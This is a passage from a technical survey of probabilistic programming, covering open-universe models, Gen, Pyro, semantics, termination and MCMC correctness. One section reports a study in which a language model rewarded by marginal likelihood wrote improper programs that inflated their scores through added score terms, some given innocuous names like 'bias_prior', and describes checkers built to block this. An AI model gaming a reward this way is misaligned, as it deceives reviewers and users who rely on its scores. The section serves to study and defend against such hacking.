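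The tenant who heard two walkers can serve as an example. The products of prior and evidence for two, three and four residents were 0.075, 0.075 and 0.0375. A guide that gives each of these numbers a probability of one third scores

1/3 × [ln(0.075 ÷ 1/3) + ln(0.075 ÷ 1/3) + ln(0.0375 ÷ 1/3)] ≈ −1.723.

The score cannot exceed the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which is ln 0.1875 ≈ −1.674. It reaches that value only if the guide matches the posterior of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If no setting of the guide's parameters matches the posterior, some error remains however long the fitting runs.

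Pyro accepts the urn program almost as written, since Python allows a loop of random length. Variational inference is harder. An engine can change a weight from 70 to 70.1 and check whether the score improves, but it cannot change the number of balls from 2 to 2.1, so it has to use noisier estimates or add up the possibilities one by one. The guide also needs parameters for every object that might exist, so engineers often set a maximum number of objects.

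Uber handed Pyro to the Linux Foundation in 2019, and version 1.9.1 came out in June 2024. Its sister project, NumPyro, offers the same style of modelling on JAX, Google's library for fast numerical computing. JAX compiles a program for arrays whose sizes are known in advance, so a NumPyro model with an unknown number of objects usually has a fixed number of slots and flags marking which are in use, much like the Exists property in most languages before BLOG.

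### Gen and programmable inference

Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues presented Gen at a programming-languages conference in 2019. Gen lets users customise the inference as well as the model, to address the slowness of general-purpose inference that Russell complained about.

Gen is built around the generative function interface, a fixed set of operations that every model supports. One operation runs the model and returns a trace. Another runs it with some choices fixed, for example to the observed data. A third, `update`, takes a trace and a list of changes, and returns the new trace and the log of the ratio of the new density to the old.

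In the urn trace above, suppose an inference program uses `update` to change the second draw from the blue ball to the green one. The density falls from 0.0133 to 0.0033, so `update` gives a ratio of 1/4. If the algorithm is equally likely to propose this change and its reverse, it should accept the change a quarter of the time.

The same operation can add an object. Adding a third ball to the existing two and supplying its colour multiplies the density by 2/9. This is the product of 1/2, for the new ball's colour, and 4/9, because each of the two draws now chooses from three balls instead of two. The acceptance rule must also account for how likely the algorithm was to propose that colour and how likely it would be to propose removing the ball again.

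With this division, someone writing an inference algorithm doesn't need to know how the model computes its densities, and an engineer can replace the algorithm without changing the model. But users who write their own algorithms can get the acceptance rule wrong. This mistake is easy to make when a step changes several things at once, as when an algorithm splits one cluster of data points into two and has to be able to merge them again.

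*Automating Involutive MCMC using Probabilistic and Differentiable Programming* (Cusumano-Towner, Lew and Mansinghka, 2020) moved much of this work into Gen. The user writes one program that proposes the details of a step and another that transforms the trace. The transformation must be an involution, meaning that applying it twice restores the starting point, just as a merge reverses a split. Gen then works out the acceptance rule and automatically detects certain mistakes in the user's programs. One of the paper's examples splits and merges clusters in a model with no upper limit on the number of clusters.

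Engineers can write Gen models in more than one language. The most flexible allows arbitrary code in Julia, the language Gen is written in. The static modelling language accepts only straight-line code and handles repetition with ready-made building blocks. Because the structure is fixed, Gen can determine which choices depend on which before a run, and can avoid recomputing everything after a change.

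The MIT Probabilistic Computing Project, led by Vikash Mansinghka, still develops the Julia version of Gen. A successor called GenJAX implements Gen's approach in JAX and can process many traces in parallel on graphics processors. Like NumPyro, it has difficulty with unknown numbers of objects because JAX arrays need fixed sizes.

### What happens to object 3 when object 2 disappears

Russell says that probabilistic programs have "an open-universe flavor" because different runs can create different objects. "Flavor" is apt because loops and recursion handle an unknown number of objects but don't determine what makes an object the same one from one run to the next. Most programs identify an object only by its position in a list, so ball 2 is whichever ball the second pass through the loop created.

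Within one trace, a ball's position is enough to identify it, so the urn program can check whether both draws picked the same ball by comparing the two positions. Position is no longer enough when an inference algorithm moves from one trace to the next.

Suppose a naturalist has five night-time photographs of foxes and uses a clustering model to work out how many foxes there are. The program chooses a number of foxes, gives each one a size and colouring, and assigns every photograph to a fox. The current trace has three foxes, but fox 2 appears in none of the photographs, so the algorithm proposes to delete it. The old fox 3 then becomes fox 2.

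| Photograph | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox before the deletion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fox after the deletion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Three of the five photographs have a new label, although the inferences about them have not changed. With a million photographs, the algorithm might have to rewrite hundreds of thousands of labels to remove one fox that appears in none of them. The average size of "fox 2" over many traces also means very little, because it mixes the sizes of different animals. It is safer to query the size of the fox in photograph B, since the photograph stays the same.

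BLOG also has a version of this problem because it numbers objects that share an origin. Its MCMC algorithm treats worlds that differ only in numbering as the same world and adjusts the acceptance rule for how many numberings are possible. George Matheos and colleagues automated steps that add and remove objects in Gen, but Zaiser and colleagues describe the required bookkeeping of positions as complicated and error-prone.

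The language that Zaiser and colleagues presented in June 2026 avoids the renumbering. Their clustering program starts by generating an unordered set of fresh names, one for each cluster, and stores each cluster's properties under its name. When the algorithm deletes a cluster, it removes that cluster's name, and the other clusters keep theirs.

The names are independent random numbers between zero and one, so two names are equal with probability zero. However, using random, unordered names complicates the density in two ways.

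Firstly, an unordered set can arise in several ways. The program could have produced the names {0.3, 0.7} by drawing 0.3 first or 0.7 first. The density must count both orders, so a set of *n* fresh names contributes a factor of *n*! (*n* factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × *n*). Without this correction, the engine would give too little weight to worlds with many objects. The urn shows how much this matters. If its balls had fresh names and the engine left out the factorials, the products for one, two and three balls would shrink by factors of 1, 2 and 6:

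| Balls | Correct posterior | Posterior without factorials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.637 |
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.276 |
| 3 | 0.306 | 0.087 |

A name in a trace can be new or refer to an existing object. Generating a new name is a continuous choice, while assigning a photograph to one of three existing foxes with equal probability is a discrete choice with probability 1/3. The density function therefore keeps a list of the names generated so far and returns zero if a name that should be new is already on it. Zaiser and colleagues compare this check to array bounds checking, and say that users can switch it off for speed once they are confident that their inference code is right.

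Stable names helped most when objects appeared and disappeared. Zaiser and colleagues timed their prototype against Gen on six models. In a clustering model with 200 data points and an unknown number of clusters, adding or removing an empty cluster took 0.24 milliseconds, against 3.61 in Gen. This advantage grows with the size of the data set, because Gen's time for the operation rises with the number of points and the prototype's does not. But the prototype was slower at moving a data point between existing clusters, taking 0.225 milliseconds against Gen's 0.032. The comparison used Gen's static language with an experimental feature turned on, and the team reported that Gen sometimes crashed or computed wrong densities.

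Fresh names track an object only along one chain of traces. Two independent runs will give the same fox different names, so anyone comparing the runs still has to match the foxes by their photographs or properties.

### How the languages compare

The prototype provides stable names, but its programs can loop only over finite collections and cannot use general recursion, which Church had from the start. This restriction lets the system derive a type for the traces from the program's text. The type lists every labelled choice and the kind of value it holds, such as a real number, a set of names or a table with one entry per name. A program that uses the same label for two different choices in sequence fails type checking before it runs.

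A trace type lists the choices a reviewer needs to check, although it doesn't show whether the prior is sensible. Church and ordinary Pyro programs don't provide this list in advance, so the reviewer has to read the code or collect traces.

| Language | Unknown number of objects | Identity of objects | Checks before running |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOG | Number statements | Origin plus a number | Declared types and one dependency statement per function; simple tests of the text can show that some models are well-formed |
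| Church | Recursion and memoised functions | Whatever the program uses, including unique values from `gensym` | Very little, since types are checked only during a run |
| Pyro | Python loops and recursion, though variational inference often needs a maximum | Usually a position in a list or array | Very little; Pyro looks for repeated names and mismatches between model and guide as they run |
| Gen | Julia loops and recursion, or building blocks for repetition in the static language | Usually a position in a list | Little in the flexible language; the named choices and their dependencies in the static one |
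| Prototype by Zaiser and colleagues | A random number of fresh names, with loops over finite collections | A fresh name that survives the deletion of other objects | The type of every trace, including all labelled choices |

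## Checking that a program defines a proper probability model

A BLOG model whose dependencies contain no cycles or infinite chains defines exactly one probability distribution. Church, Pyro and Gen accept programs of almost any structure, and many of these run without an error message even though they define no proper probability model. An engineer needs to know what model such a program is supposed to define before they can find the fault.

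### What a semantics has to deliver

A semantics specifies which distribution a program stands for. Without one, nobody can say that an inference engine is wrong, because the engine's behaviour is the only account of what the program means. According to *Semantics for probabilistic programming* (Staton, Yang and colleagues, 2016), languages such as Church still largely lacked a semantics in 2016. Their designers mostly explained programs through a simulation algorithm and then judged other algorithms against it.

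The rule Staton and colleagues proposed covers three operations. `sample` draws a value from a distribution. `score` multiplies the current run's weight by a number, usually the density of something observed. `norm` divides each run's weight by the average weight, which is the marginal likelihood, to produce the posterior.

There is no posterior if the average weight is zero or infinite, and both are explicit errors in the semantics. The average is zero when the evidence is impossible, as if the tenant heard five walkers in a flat with at most four residents. As an example of an infinite average, Staton and colleagues draw *x* from an exponential distribution, whose density is e⁻ˣ, and give the run a score of eˣ. The density times the score is 1 for every *x* from zero upwards, so the total is infinite. Simulation would hardly reveal this, because any finite number of runs has a finite average.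 Here that average grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of runs, so it can look almost settled.

Continuous choices require measure theory, which assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes. A draw from a bell curve, for example, has probability zero of landing on any particular number but probability one half of landing below the mean. Staton and colleagues use measure theory to interpret each program as a distribution over pairs of a weight and a result, and they build the meaning of a program from the meanings of its parts. This lets them prove that two programs are equivalent, for example that swapping two independent lines doesn't change a program's meaning. *A Lambda-Calculus Foundation for Universal Probabilistic Programming* defines the meaning of Church-style programs in two ways, by weighting individual traces and by assigning a distribution to the program directly.

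Church programs can also draw a whole function at random, such as a curve relating children's ages to their heights. Standard measure theory can't handle this in general. No choice of which sets of functions have probabilities makes the space of all functions on the real numbers behave properly when a program applies a random function to a number. Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017) solved this problem with quasi-Borel spaces in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*. A quasi-Borel space is defined by the permitted ways of turning a random real number into a random member of the space, rather than by which sets have probabilities. A function from one space to another is acceptable if it turns every permitted random member of the first into a permitted random member of the second. The acceptable functions themselves form a quasi-Borel space. *Probabilistic Programming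 Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) points out that probability theory stays the same for ordinary quantities such as numbers. An engineer's existing models therefore keep their meaning.

### Programs that may never finish

Suppose a program generates a family of foxes. It creates one fox, then with probability 0.6 calls itself twice to create two cubs. Otherwise that branch stops. If *q* is the probability that the program finishes, then *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², because if the fox has cubs, both of their branches have to finish too. The correct solution is the smaller one, 2/3, so the probabilities of all the finite traces add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

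If an engineer set a generous time limit and discarded the unfinished runs, the remaining runs would overrepresent small families, which are more likely to finish. Among the finished runs, the first fox has cubs with probability 0.6 × (2/3)² ÷ (2/3) = 0.4. The engine would therefore report results for a model with 0.4 in place of 0.6, with no sign of the change in its output.

If the engineer had typed 0.4, the program would finish with probability one and create five foxes on average. Finishing with probability one is called almost-sure termination, meaning endless runs are conceivable but have probability zero. With 0.5, the program also terminates almost surely, so its distribution is proper. But the average number of foxes is infinite, and anyone who runs the program often enough will see some extremely long runs.

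*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) proves that checking this property is Π⁰₂-complete, even for a single input. This makes it as hard as any question of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that…", where a computer can check the condition that follows. Even a machine that could answer every halting question could not answer all questions of this form. If an ordinary program halts, running it for long enough confirms that it does. Almost-sure termination requires that for every margin above zero, there is a number of steps by which the program has finished with probability at least one minus that margin. Running the program can confirm this for only one margin at a time, so it can never cover them all.

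That result covers all programs, but an engineer needs an answer for only one. In the fox program with 0.4, the number of calls waiting to run rises by one with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. This average drop of 0.2 per step is enough to prove that the program finishes. A language designer can also remove the problem by allowing loops only over finite collections, as Zaiser and colleagues did.

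### Counting the same reading twice

A program can finish every time and still add up to the wrong total. This one estimates a person's height from a single reading:

```
height = sample("height", normal(170, 10))
observe(reading, normal(height, sigma))
observe(reading, normal(height, sigma))
```

The third line repeats the second, so the engine multiplies by the density of the reading twice. For a reading *y*, a height *h* and a standard deviation *σ*, the squared density is

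1/(2πσ²) × exp(−(*y* − *h*)²/σ²).

The exponential part integrates to σ√π over all possible readings, so the total is 1/(2σ√π), which is 0.28 for σ = 1 and 2.8 for σ = 0.1. The total should be 1, since some reading has to occur. The height doesn't appear in the result, so changing the prior doesn't change the total.

The total also depends on the units. If σ is 0.1 metres, rewriting the same model in centimetres makes σ 10 and reduces the total from 2.8 to 0.028. The total is 1 when σ is about 0.282, so a test at that setting would miss the mistake.

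`norm` doesn't report an error here, because for any given reading the average weight is positive and finite. It returns a posterior that is too narrow, as if two independent instruments had given the same reading.

Conversely, a program can have a usable posterior without defining a proper probability model. Statisticians often use a flat prior, which treats every height from minus infinity to infinity as equally plausible. With one reading, the posterior is a bell curve centred on that reading. But the marginal likelihood is 1 for every possible reading, so the total over all readings is infinite. The program therefore makes no prediction about data, and its marginal likelihood isn't comparable with that of a proper model.

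### Mixing probabilities with densities

Some quantities are partly continuous and partly discrete. A bathroom scale, for example, gives a continuous range of weights up to its limit, then the same number for everyone heavier. Wu, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues showed in *Discrete-Continuous Mixtures in Probabilistic Programming* (2018) that several languages handled such cases incorrectly.

In their example, an American student has a perfect grade of 4.0 with probability 0.01, and otherwise a grade drawn uniformly between 0 and 4. An Indian student's grade follows the same rule, with 10 as the perfect grade. A particular student is equally likely to be American or Indian, and has a grade of exactly 4.0.

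A standard sampler gives American runs a weight of 0.01 and Indian runs a weight of 0.99/10 = 0.099. It concludes that the student is Indian with probability 0.099/0.109, or 91 per cent. But 0.01 is a probability and 0.099 is a density, which becomes a probability only when multiplied by the width of an interval. The right answer emerges from asking how likely each student is to have a grade just below or equal to 4.0, and then narrowing the interval:

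| Width of interval | Chance if American | Chance if Indian | Posterior for American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0348 | 0.0099 | 0.778 |
| 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.00099 | 0.926 |
| 0.001 | 0.0102 | 0.000099 | 0.990 |

In the limit, the student is certainly American.

Stan, a language widely used by statisticians, and several other languages avoided the error by not allowing such mixtures. BLOG, Church, Venture and Anglican let engineers write them but could return wrong answers. Wu and colleagues' algorithm counts, alongside each sample's weight, how many observations contributed a density instead of a probability, then uses only the samples with the lowest count. They proved that the resulting estimate converges to the right answer. Without this correction, more computation doesn't remove the error. In their aircraft-tracking test, each of six radars usually reported exactly its maximum range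 when the aircraft was beyond it, and the uncorrected algorithm converged to the wrong position.

Engines have since improved. *Inference of Probabilistic Programs with Moment-Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) ran versions of the same three problems on four engines, including BLOG and an exact method in Pyro. All four gave exact answers when they finished, but one timed out on aircraft tracking.

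Wu and colleagues also extended the theorem about BLOG to cover continuous variables and mixtures, which Milch's original proof left out. The radar model, with its positions and velocities, is now proven to define a proper probability model. But their condition is stricter in one way, because their graph has an arrow for everything a statement mentions, even when the dependency is inactive. The hurricane model's graph therefore contains a loop, and the new theorem doesn't cover it.

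### Posteriors that no algorithm can compute

Even when a program defines a proper distribution, the posterior may be impossible to compute. In *On the computability of conditional probability*, Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) constructed two random quantities that a program can generate together to any precision. No program can compute the distribution of one given the other, because such a program would also solve the halting problem.

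The difficulty comes from conditioning on an exact real number. An engine can't rely on a run reproducing infinitely many digits, so it needs a density to weight the runs, and this pair has none that a program can compute. The result rules out any inference engine, however slow, that works for every program. It is less of a concern for any particular sensor model, because Ackerman and colleagues also proved that the posterior becomes computable if independent noise with a smooth enough, computable density blurs the measurement. Real instruments have noise, and this is a good reason to include it in the model.

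### When a language model writes the program

People make these mistakes by accident, but an AI system rewarded for high scores has an incentive to make them. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* by training a language model to write probabilistic programs, with the marginal likelihood as the reward.

Marginal likelihood is a sensible reward as long as the program is proper. A proper program's probabilities over all possible data sets add up to one, so it can give more probability to some data only by giving less to others. For example, if a coin is tossed three times and every bias is equally likely, three heads has probability 1/4, three tails has 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences has 1/12, for a total of one. If the program multiplies every score by 10,000, the total becomes 10,000, and the program scores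 far higher on any data without modeling the coin any better.

Karwowski and colleagues call this likelihood hacking. For fixed inputs, let Z(*y*) be the total weight of the program's runs when the data are *y*. The program hacks the likelihood if, for at least one setting of its inputs, the sum or integral of Z(*y*) over all possible data sets is not one. The definition also covers totals below one, so the height program meets it when σ = 1, even though counting the reading twice lowers its score.

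The team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters, to write probabilistic programs in PyMC, a Python library. The data were three coin tosses. At each training step the language model wrote up to 800 programs, and the training procedure reinforced those that scored above the average for their prompt. The reward was the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, which an engine estimated by sampling. A proper model of coin tosses can't score above zero, apart from estimation error, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive.

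Because there were only eight possible data sets, the team could also estimate a program's total directly, which they did for five to ten programs every five steps. By step 5, one of the eight programs they checked in each run was improper.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs written | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with an added score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
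| Programs with a reward above zero | 64 | 42 |
| Highest share of improper programs in any one check | 12.5% | 20.0% |

The added score terms used `pm.Potential`, a PyMC feature that adds any number to the logarithm of the density. One program added a constant that multiplied its likelihood by about 10,000. Others added terms that grew as the coin's bias approached a particular value, such as zero or one half. These terms had names such as "bias_prior" or "regularisation", which a reviewer might take for normal statistical practice. The highest rewards reached the cap of 20, which corresponds to a claimed probability of about 485 million.

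The exploits appeared quickly but remained rare. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of the programs that ran had a reward above zero, and the highest shares in the table come from tiny samples. The prompt had also listed `pm.Potential` among the permitted features. Untrained language models produced exploits less than 1 per cent of the time, but that figure comes from seven other models and a different detection method, and one of the catalogued exploits dates from step 0. The experiment therefore shows that a small model finds these exploits almost immediately, but it provides much weaker evidence about how far training increases their frequency.

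### A language without the loopholes

Karwowski and colleagues then defined a small language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three restrictions:

1. The program must observe each data point exactly once, and may not use its value for anything else beforehand.
2. The program may not add arbitrary scores.
3. The program may not add two densities together, since the sum would integrate to two. It can still mix them with weights that sum to one.

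They proved that the joint density of the data integrates to one over all possible data sets, for every program in this language and every setting of the inputs. Each data point contributes one factor to the joint density, and that factor is a proper density given the data that came before it. Integrating over the last data point gives one and removes its factor, and repeating this removes all the others. A checker can enforce the language's rules by reading the program, without running inference.

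The proof covers an idealised language with exact real numbers and no recursion or higher-order functions. It therefore doesn't extend to open-universe programs that create an unlimited number of objects, and the team warns that recursion might make checking the rules undecidable. The proof also allows infinite density at isolated values. Suppose a reading has mean zero and its standard deviation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The total probability is one, but the density at exactly zero is infinite, so the program would have no posterior if an instrument rounded a reading to zero.

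The team built two checkers for real languages. SafePyMC examines a compiled PyMC model before inference and rejects score terms, custom densities and observations that don't come from the supplied data. In one test, it rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the one honest model. The test was fairly easy because the team had picked the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to catch them all. Testing one honest model also provides little evidence of how often SafePyMC rejects honest models. On a larger set of 37,339 working programs, it rejected all 116 with a reward above zero. An audit of 108 of these found evidence of hacking in 86 and was inconclusive for the other 22. SafePyMC can never be complete, since Python code can alter almost anything while it runs.

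Stan is more restricted, so its programs are easier to check. SafeStan, a prototype built into the Stan compiler, requires each protected data variable to appear in exactly one observation and each parameter to have exactly one proper prior. The team translated the PyMC programs into Stan and checked them with a lighter version of SafeStan during 12 training steps. This version penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`.

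Checks of the totals found 11 improper programs among 961 from runs without a gate, and none among 218 from runs with the SafeStan gate. At the same underlying rate, a sample of 218 would contain no improper programs about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the gate changed what the model wrote. There were also no improper programs among the 420 sampled from runs with another gate, which used a language model as the judge.

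The restrictions exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62 per cent fitted SafeStan with minor changes or none. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that this would rise to 79.5 per cent if modellers replaced flat priors with very wide proper ones and SafeStan had a built-in way to write mixtures. A language model translated and sorted the models, though the team checked the compatible versions by running them against the originals. Excluding legitimate models may be a serious drawback for a human expert, but it is easier to justify when an AI system writes thousands of programs that nobody will read.

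### A proper model can still be a bad one

The theorem guarantees that, for proper programs, a higher average score on new data means a closer match to the true distribution. This is because the average score equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the program's distribution is from the true one.

Normalisation doesn't guarantee that a model fits the data well. A program that treats every coin as fair gives each of the eight sequences probability 1/8, and these add up to one. If the coins actually have biases spread evenly from zero to one, this program scores −2.08 on average, while the program with the unknown bias scores −1.94. Both programs pass every normalisation check, so data are needed to tell which fits better.

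Programs also have to be scored on new data. If the training data were three heads, a program that assigns probability 1 to three heads would obey all three rules and get a perfect score of zero, but it would score minus infinity on any sequence with a tail. The formal definition of the task avoids this problem by scoring programs on data their author hasn't seen, but the rewards in the coin experiment were based on the training data.

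## Proving that the inference engine is correct

A proper model and its evidence determine the posterior, whichever inference algorithm is used. In the urn with up to three balls and two "blue" readings, the posterior probabilities of one, two and three balls are 0.372, 0.322 and 0.306. An engine that settles on any other figures is wrong. Engineers can therefore use the posterior as a specification. They can test an engine on models small enough to solve by hand and try to prove that it reaches the right posterior for a whole class of models.

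Most of the proofs for open-universe engines concern MCMC, the random walk over worlds. They must show that in the long run the walk visits each world in proportion to its posterior probability, even though some worlds contain more objects than others.

### One step that adds a ball

In Metropolis–Hastings, the most widely used kind of MCMC, the engine proposes a change to the current world *w* and then accepts or rejects the new world *w′*. It accepts with probability

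min(1, [*p*(*w′*) × *q*(*w′* → *w*)] / [*p*(*w*) × *q*(*w* → *w′*)]).

Here *p* is the joint density of a world and the evidence, and *q* is the probability of proposing one world from the other. The marginal likelihood cancels, so the engine doesn't need it. The *q* terms stop the walk from favouring worlds merely because the engine proposes them often.

Suppose the urn has two balls and both draws picked ball 1. The engine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to add a ball or remove the highest-numbered one, and it picks a new ball's colour with another fair toss. It now proposes adding a third ball, coloured blue.

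- The density changes by a factor of 2/9, as in the example of Gen's `update`.
- The probability of proposing this ball was 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The probability of proposing the way back is 1/2, since removal needs no colour.

The acceptance probability is 2/9 × (1/2) ÷ (1/4) = 4/9. The probability of the colour cancels because it appears in both the density and the proposal. For the reverse step the ratio is 9/4, so the engine always accepts. If a draw had picked the ball that the engine proposed to remove, the smaller world would have density zero and the engine would reject it.

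If an engineer forgot the *q* terms, the engine would accept the new ball with probability 2/9. Each extra ball would then make a world half as likely as it should be, and the walk would settle on probabilities of 0.610, 0.265 and 0.126. The engine would run without errors, and the probabilities would still add up to one, apart from rounding.

Continuous properties need more care, because a world with an extra ball has an extra dimension. If each ball has a weight in kilograms, adding a ball multiplies the world's probability density by a factor with units of 1/kg. The proposal density for the new weight has the same units, so dividing by it cancels them. Without the *q* terms, the answer would depend on whether the engineer worked in kilograms or grams.

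Some steps also transform existing values. An engine might split a ball of weight *w* into two balls of weights *w* − *u* and *w* + *u*, where *u* is a random offset. This maps a small square of values for *w* and *u* to a region of twice the area in the two new weights, so the acceptance ratio needs a factor of 2. The reverse step, which merges the two balls, needs a factor of 1/2. Statisticians call this factor the Jacobian, and it is easy to leave out of handwritten code.

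### What BLOG's convergence theorem promises

BLOG's MCMC algorithm converges to the correct answer for any well-formed model, under the usual ergodicity conditions. Russell states this result in *Unifying Logic and Probability* and credits the proof to Milch's thesis.

The theorem must cover infinite worlds. In the radar model, every aircraft has a position at every future time step, which no computer can store. BLOG's algorithm therefore walks over partial worlds, which contain only the variables that the evidence and the query depend on, directly or indirectly. A partial world in the radar model leaves out positions after the last time step that the evidence or query involves. Each partial world represents all the complete worlds that agree with it, and no complete world belongs to two partial ones, so the algorithm can add up probabilities over partial worlds without missing or double-counting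 anything.

Ergodicity means roughly that the walk can get from any world with non-zero posterior probability to any other, and doesn't cycle through them at fixed intervals. This can fail even in a tiny model. In the program that rolls three dice and observes a total of 13, an engine that changes one die at a time rejects every change, because each one alters the total. The walk stays at its first trace forever, so the engine reports that the second die is certainly even or certainly odd, depending on that trace. An engine that changes two dice together can reach all 21 traces.

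The guarantee also holds only in the limit of infinitely many steps. Russell notes that the mixing time, the number of steps the walk needs before its samples reflect the posterior, depends heavily on the probabilities in the model.

### Gibbs sampling when variables come and go

BLOG's default engine picks one hidden variable at random and draws a new value from its distribution given the variables it depends on. The engine considers the variables that depend on the chosen one only when it decides whether to accept the new value. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues, 2010) shows that most of the acceptance ratio then cancels. The ratio reduces to the number of hidden variables before the step divided by the number after it, times the factor by which the probability of the dependent variables changes.

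Their radar example has helicopters and fixed-wing planes. Only helicopters have a rotor length, but either type can produce a pattern called a blade flash. In their model, the probability of a flash is 0.9 for a helicopter with a short rotor and 0.1 for a plane. Suppose that one aircraft in five is a helicopter, the radar shows a flash, and in the current world it came from a plane. The aircraft's type is the only hidden variable in that world. If the engine proposes a short-rotor helicopter, the proposed world has two hidden variables, type and rotor length. The ratio is 1/2 × 0.9/0.1 = 4.5, so the engine accepts. The factor of 1/2 is needed because in the larger world the engine picks the type to change only half the time, so it proposes the reverse move less often.

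The engine proposes a helicopter only one time in five, even though the flash suggests one. This weakness can be much worse with continuous quantities. If a ball's weight could be anything from 0 to 100, and the scale is accurate to about one unit, a draw from the prior lands within two units of the reading about 4 per cent of the time, and the engine will reject most of the other draws.

Gibbs sampling avoids these rejections by scoring every possible value of a variable against the evidence and choosing in proportion to the scores. This is difficult in an open universe because the engine needs a rotor length to score "helicopter", and a plane doesn't have one. An earlier method added the missing variables to the current world before scoring. But in a plane's world, the rotor length can only be null, which is impossible for a helicopter, so the engine would never change the type.

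Arora and colleagues reversed the order. Their engine first removes the variables whose relevance depends on the aircraft's type. It then builds a candidate world for each of the other types and draws any missing variables inside that world. To score each candidate, the engine multiplies the probability of the type by the probability of the remaining variables that depend on it, then divides by the number of hidden variables. In this example, the plane scores 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.08 and the short-rotor helicopter scores 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ 2 = 0.09, so the engine chooses the helicopter 53 per cent of the time.

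They proved on paper that this rule satisfies detailed balance, which means that once the walk follows the posterior, it moves from any world to another as often as it moves back. The proof covers variables with finitely many values. For other variables, their engine uses Metropolis–Hastings. It changes the number of objects by adding or removing aircraft that have no blips. During start-up, these additions and removals ignore the evidence to get the walk moving. Detailed balance doesn't hold in that phase, so its samples should not count towards the answer.

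In the radar test, the new engine reached the true probability in less than a second. BLOG's older engine was still not close after 30 seconds, even though the convergence theorem applies to its algorithm.

### How engines fail in practice

A proof about an algorithm doesn't cover mistakes in the code that implements it. Many of these mistakes come from attempts to make the code faster. Recomputing a whole density at every step is slow, so engines store intermediate results and update only what has changed. Gen's *How to Customize Incremental Computation* gives the example of a sum over a long list. If a few entries change, the software can adjust the old sum instead of adding everything up again.

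Such a cache gives wrong answers if the engine misses a dependency. Suppose an urn holds a single ball and both readings are "blue". The ball is blue with probability 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent. If the engine misses the second reading's dependence on the ball's colour, it keeps the old value for that reading and compares 0.8 with 0.2 instead of 0.64 with 0.04. It then converges to 80 per cent, and running it for longer doesn't correct the error.

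Zaiser and colleagues got a wrong result from Gen in this way when they ran a model that sorts data points into two clusters. They traced the error to a bug in Gen's incremental computation. They also found that Gen did not correctly track changes to tuples (values bundled together), so they had to generate the clusters' means and spreads in separate loops. For their timings, they had switched on Gen's finer-grained caching, which is undocumented and off by default because of bugs and limited support. Their experience is therefore weaker evidence about Gen's default settings.

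Users have also reported problems outside that feature. When Gen's `update` changes a trace, it also returns the old values it replaced or dropped, which an inference algorithm needs to calculate the probability of the reverse step. The GitHub report *Error in discard returned by update for DynamicDSLTrace with hierarchical addresses* describes errors in those values for models that are written in Gen's flexible language and group their choices under nested names.

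Another case, from a 2023 GitHub discussion, is particularly relevant to open universes. A program makes a hidden choice *x*, and the choice *y* is missing from some traces. The evidence is that *y* equals 0, which is possible only if *x* is true. Gen's default proposal nevertheless returned "*x* is false" with probability 0.99999 and gave those traces full weight. The contributor who described this thought that Gen doesn't define what its operations should do in such cases. An engineer could easily write such evidence by accident, for example by observing the footsteps of a third resident in a model where there may be only two.

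One defence is to let the cache do unnecessary work rather than risk missing necessary work. Swift, the BLOG compiler by Wu and colleagues, must identify which variables might gain or lose dependencies when a value changes. Finding the exact set at compile time is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases. Swift instead uses a larger set that is easy to compute and contains every variable that matters. The extra entries take some time to process but do not affect the answer, and Swift was still 12 to 326 times faster than the other engines in the team's tests.

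### Proofs about densities and compilers

Zaiser and colleagues responded to Gen's bugs by separating probability from caching. Their system first compiles a probabilistic program into a deterministic program that computes the density of a given trace. It then turns this program into a faster version that stores intermediate results. The team proved that the first program returns the correct density for every trace. They also proved, without having to reason about probability, that the faster version agrees with a fresh calculation after any sequence of valid changes.

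Correct caching depends on knowing what has stayed the same. In this design, each change to a simple value carries a "same" flag, and a change is valid only if the old and new values are equal whenever that flag is set. Each operation passes this information to the next. The caching theorem shows that the flags remain correct through tuples, functions and loops, so the engine can safely skip the parts of a loop that have not changed.

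Both proofs are on paper and cover programs that loop over finite collections. The Julia prototype follows the same algorithms but uses different programming techniques from the formal version, so the theorems apply to its design, not its code. The theorems also cover only the density. Users still supply the proposal and the correction for its probabilities, and could repeat the mistake that made worlds with more balls too unlikely.

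Other researchers have used proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof mechanically. *Deriving Probability Density Functions from Probabilistic Functional Programs* (2017) presents a compiler that is implemented and proved correct. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2017) describes a version of this compiler for a similar small language, built in the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle can generate the running code from the verified definitions, which removes much of the risk that the implementation differs from the design.

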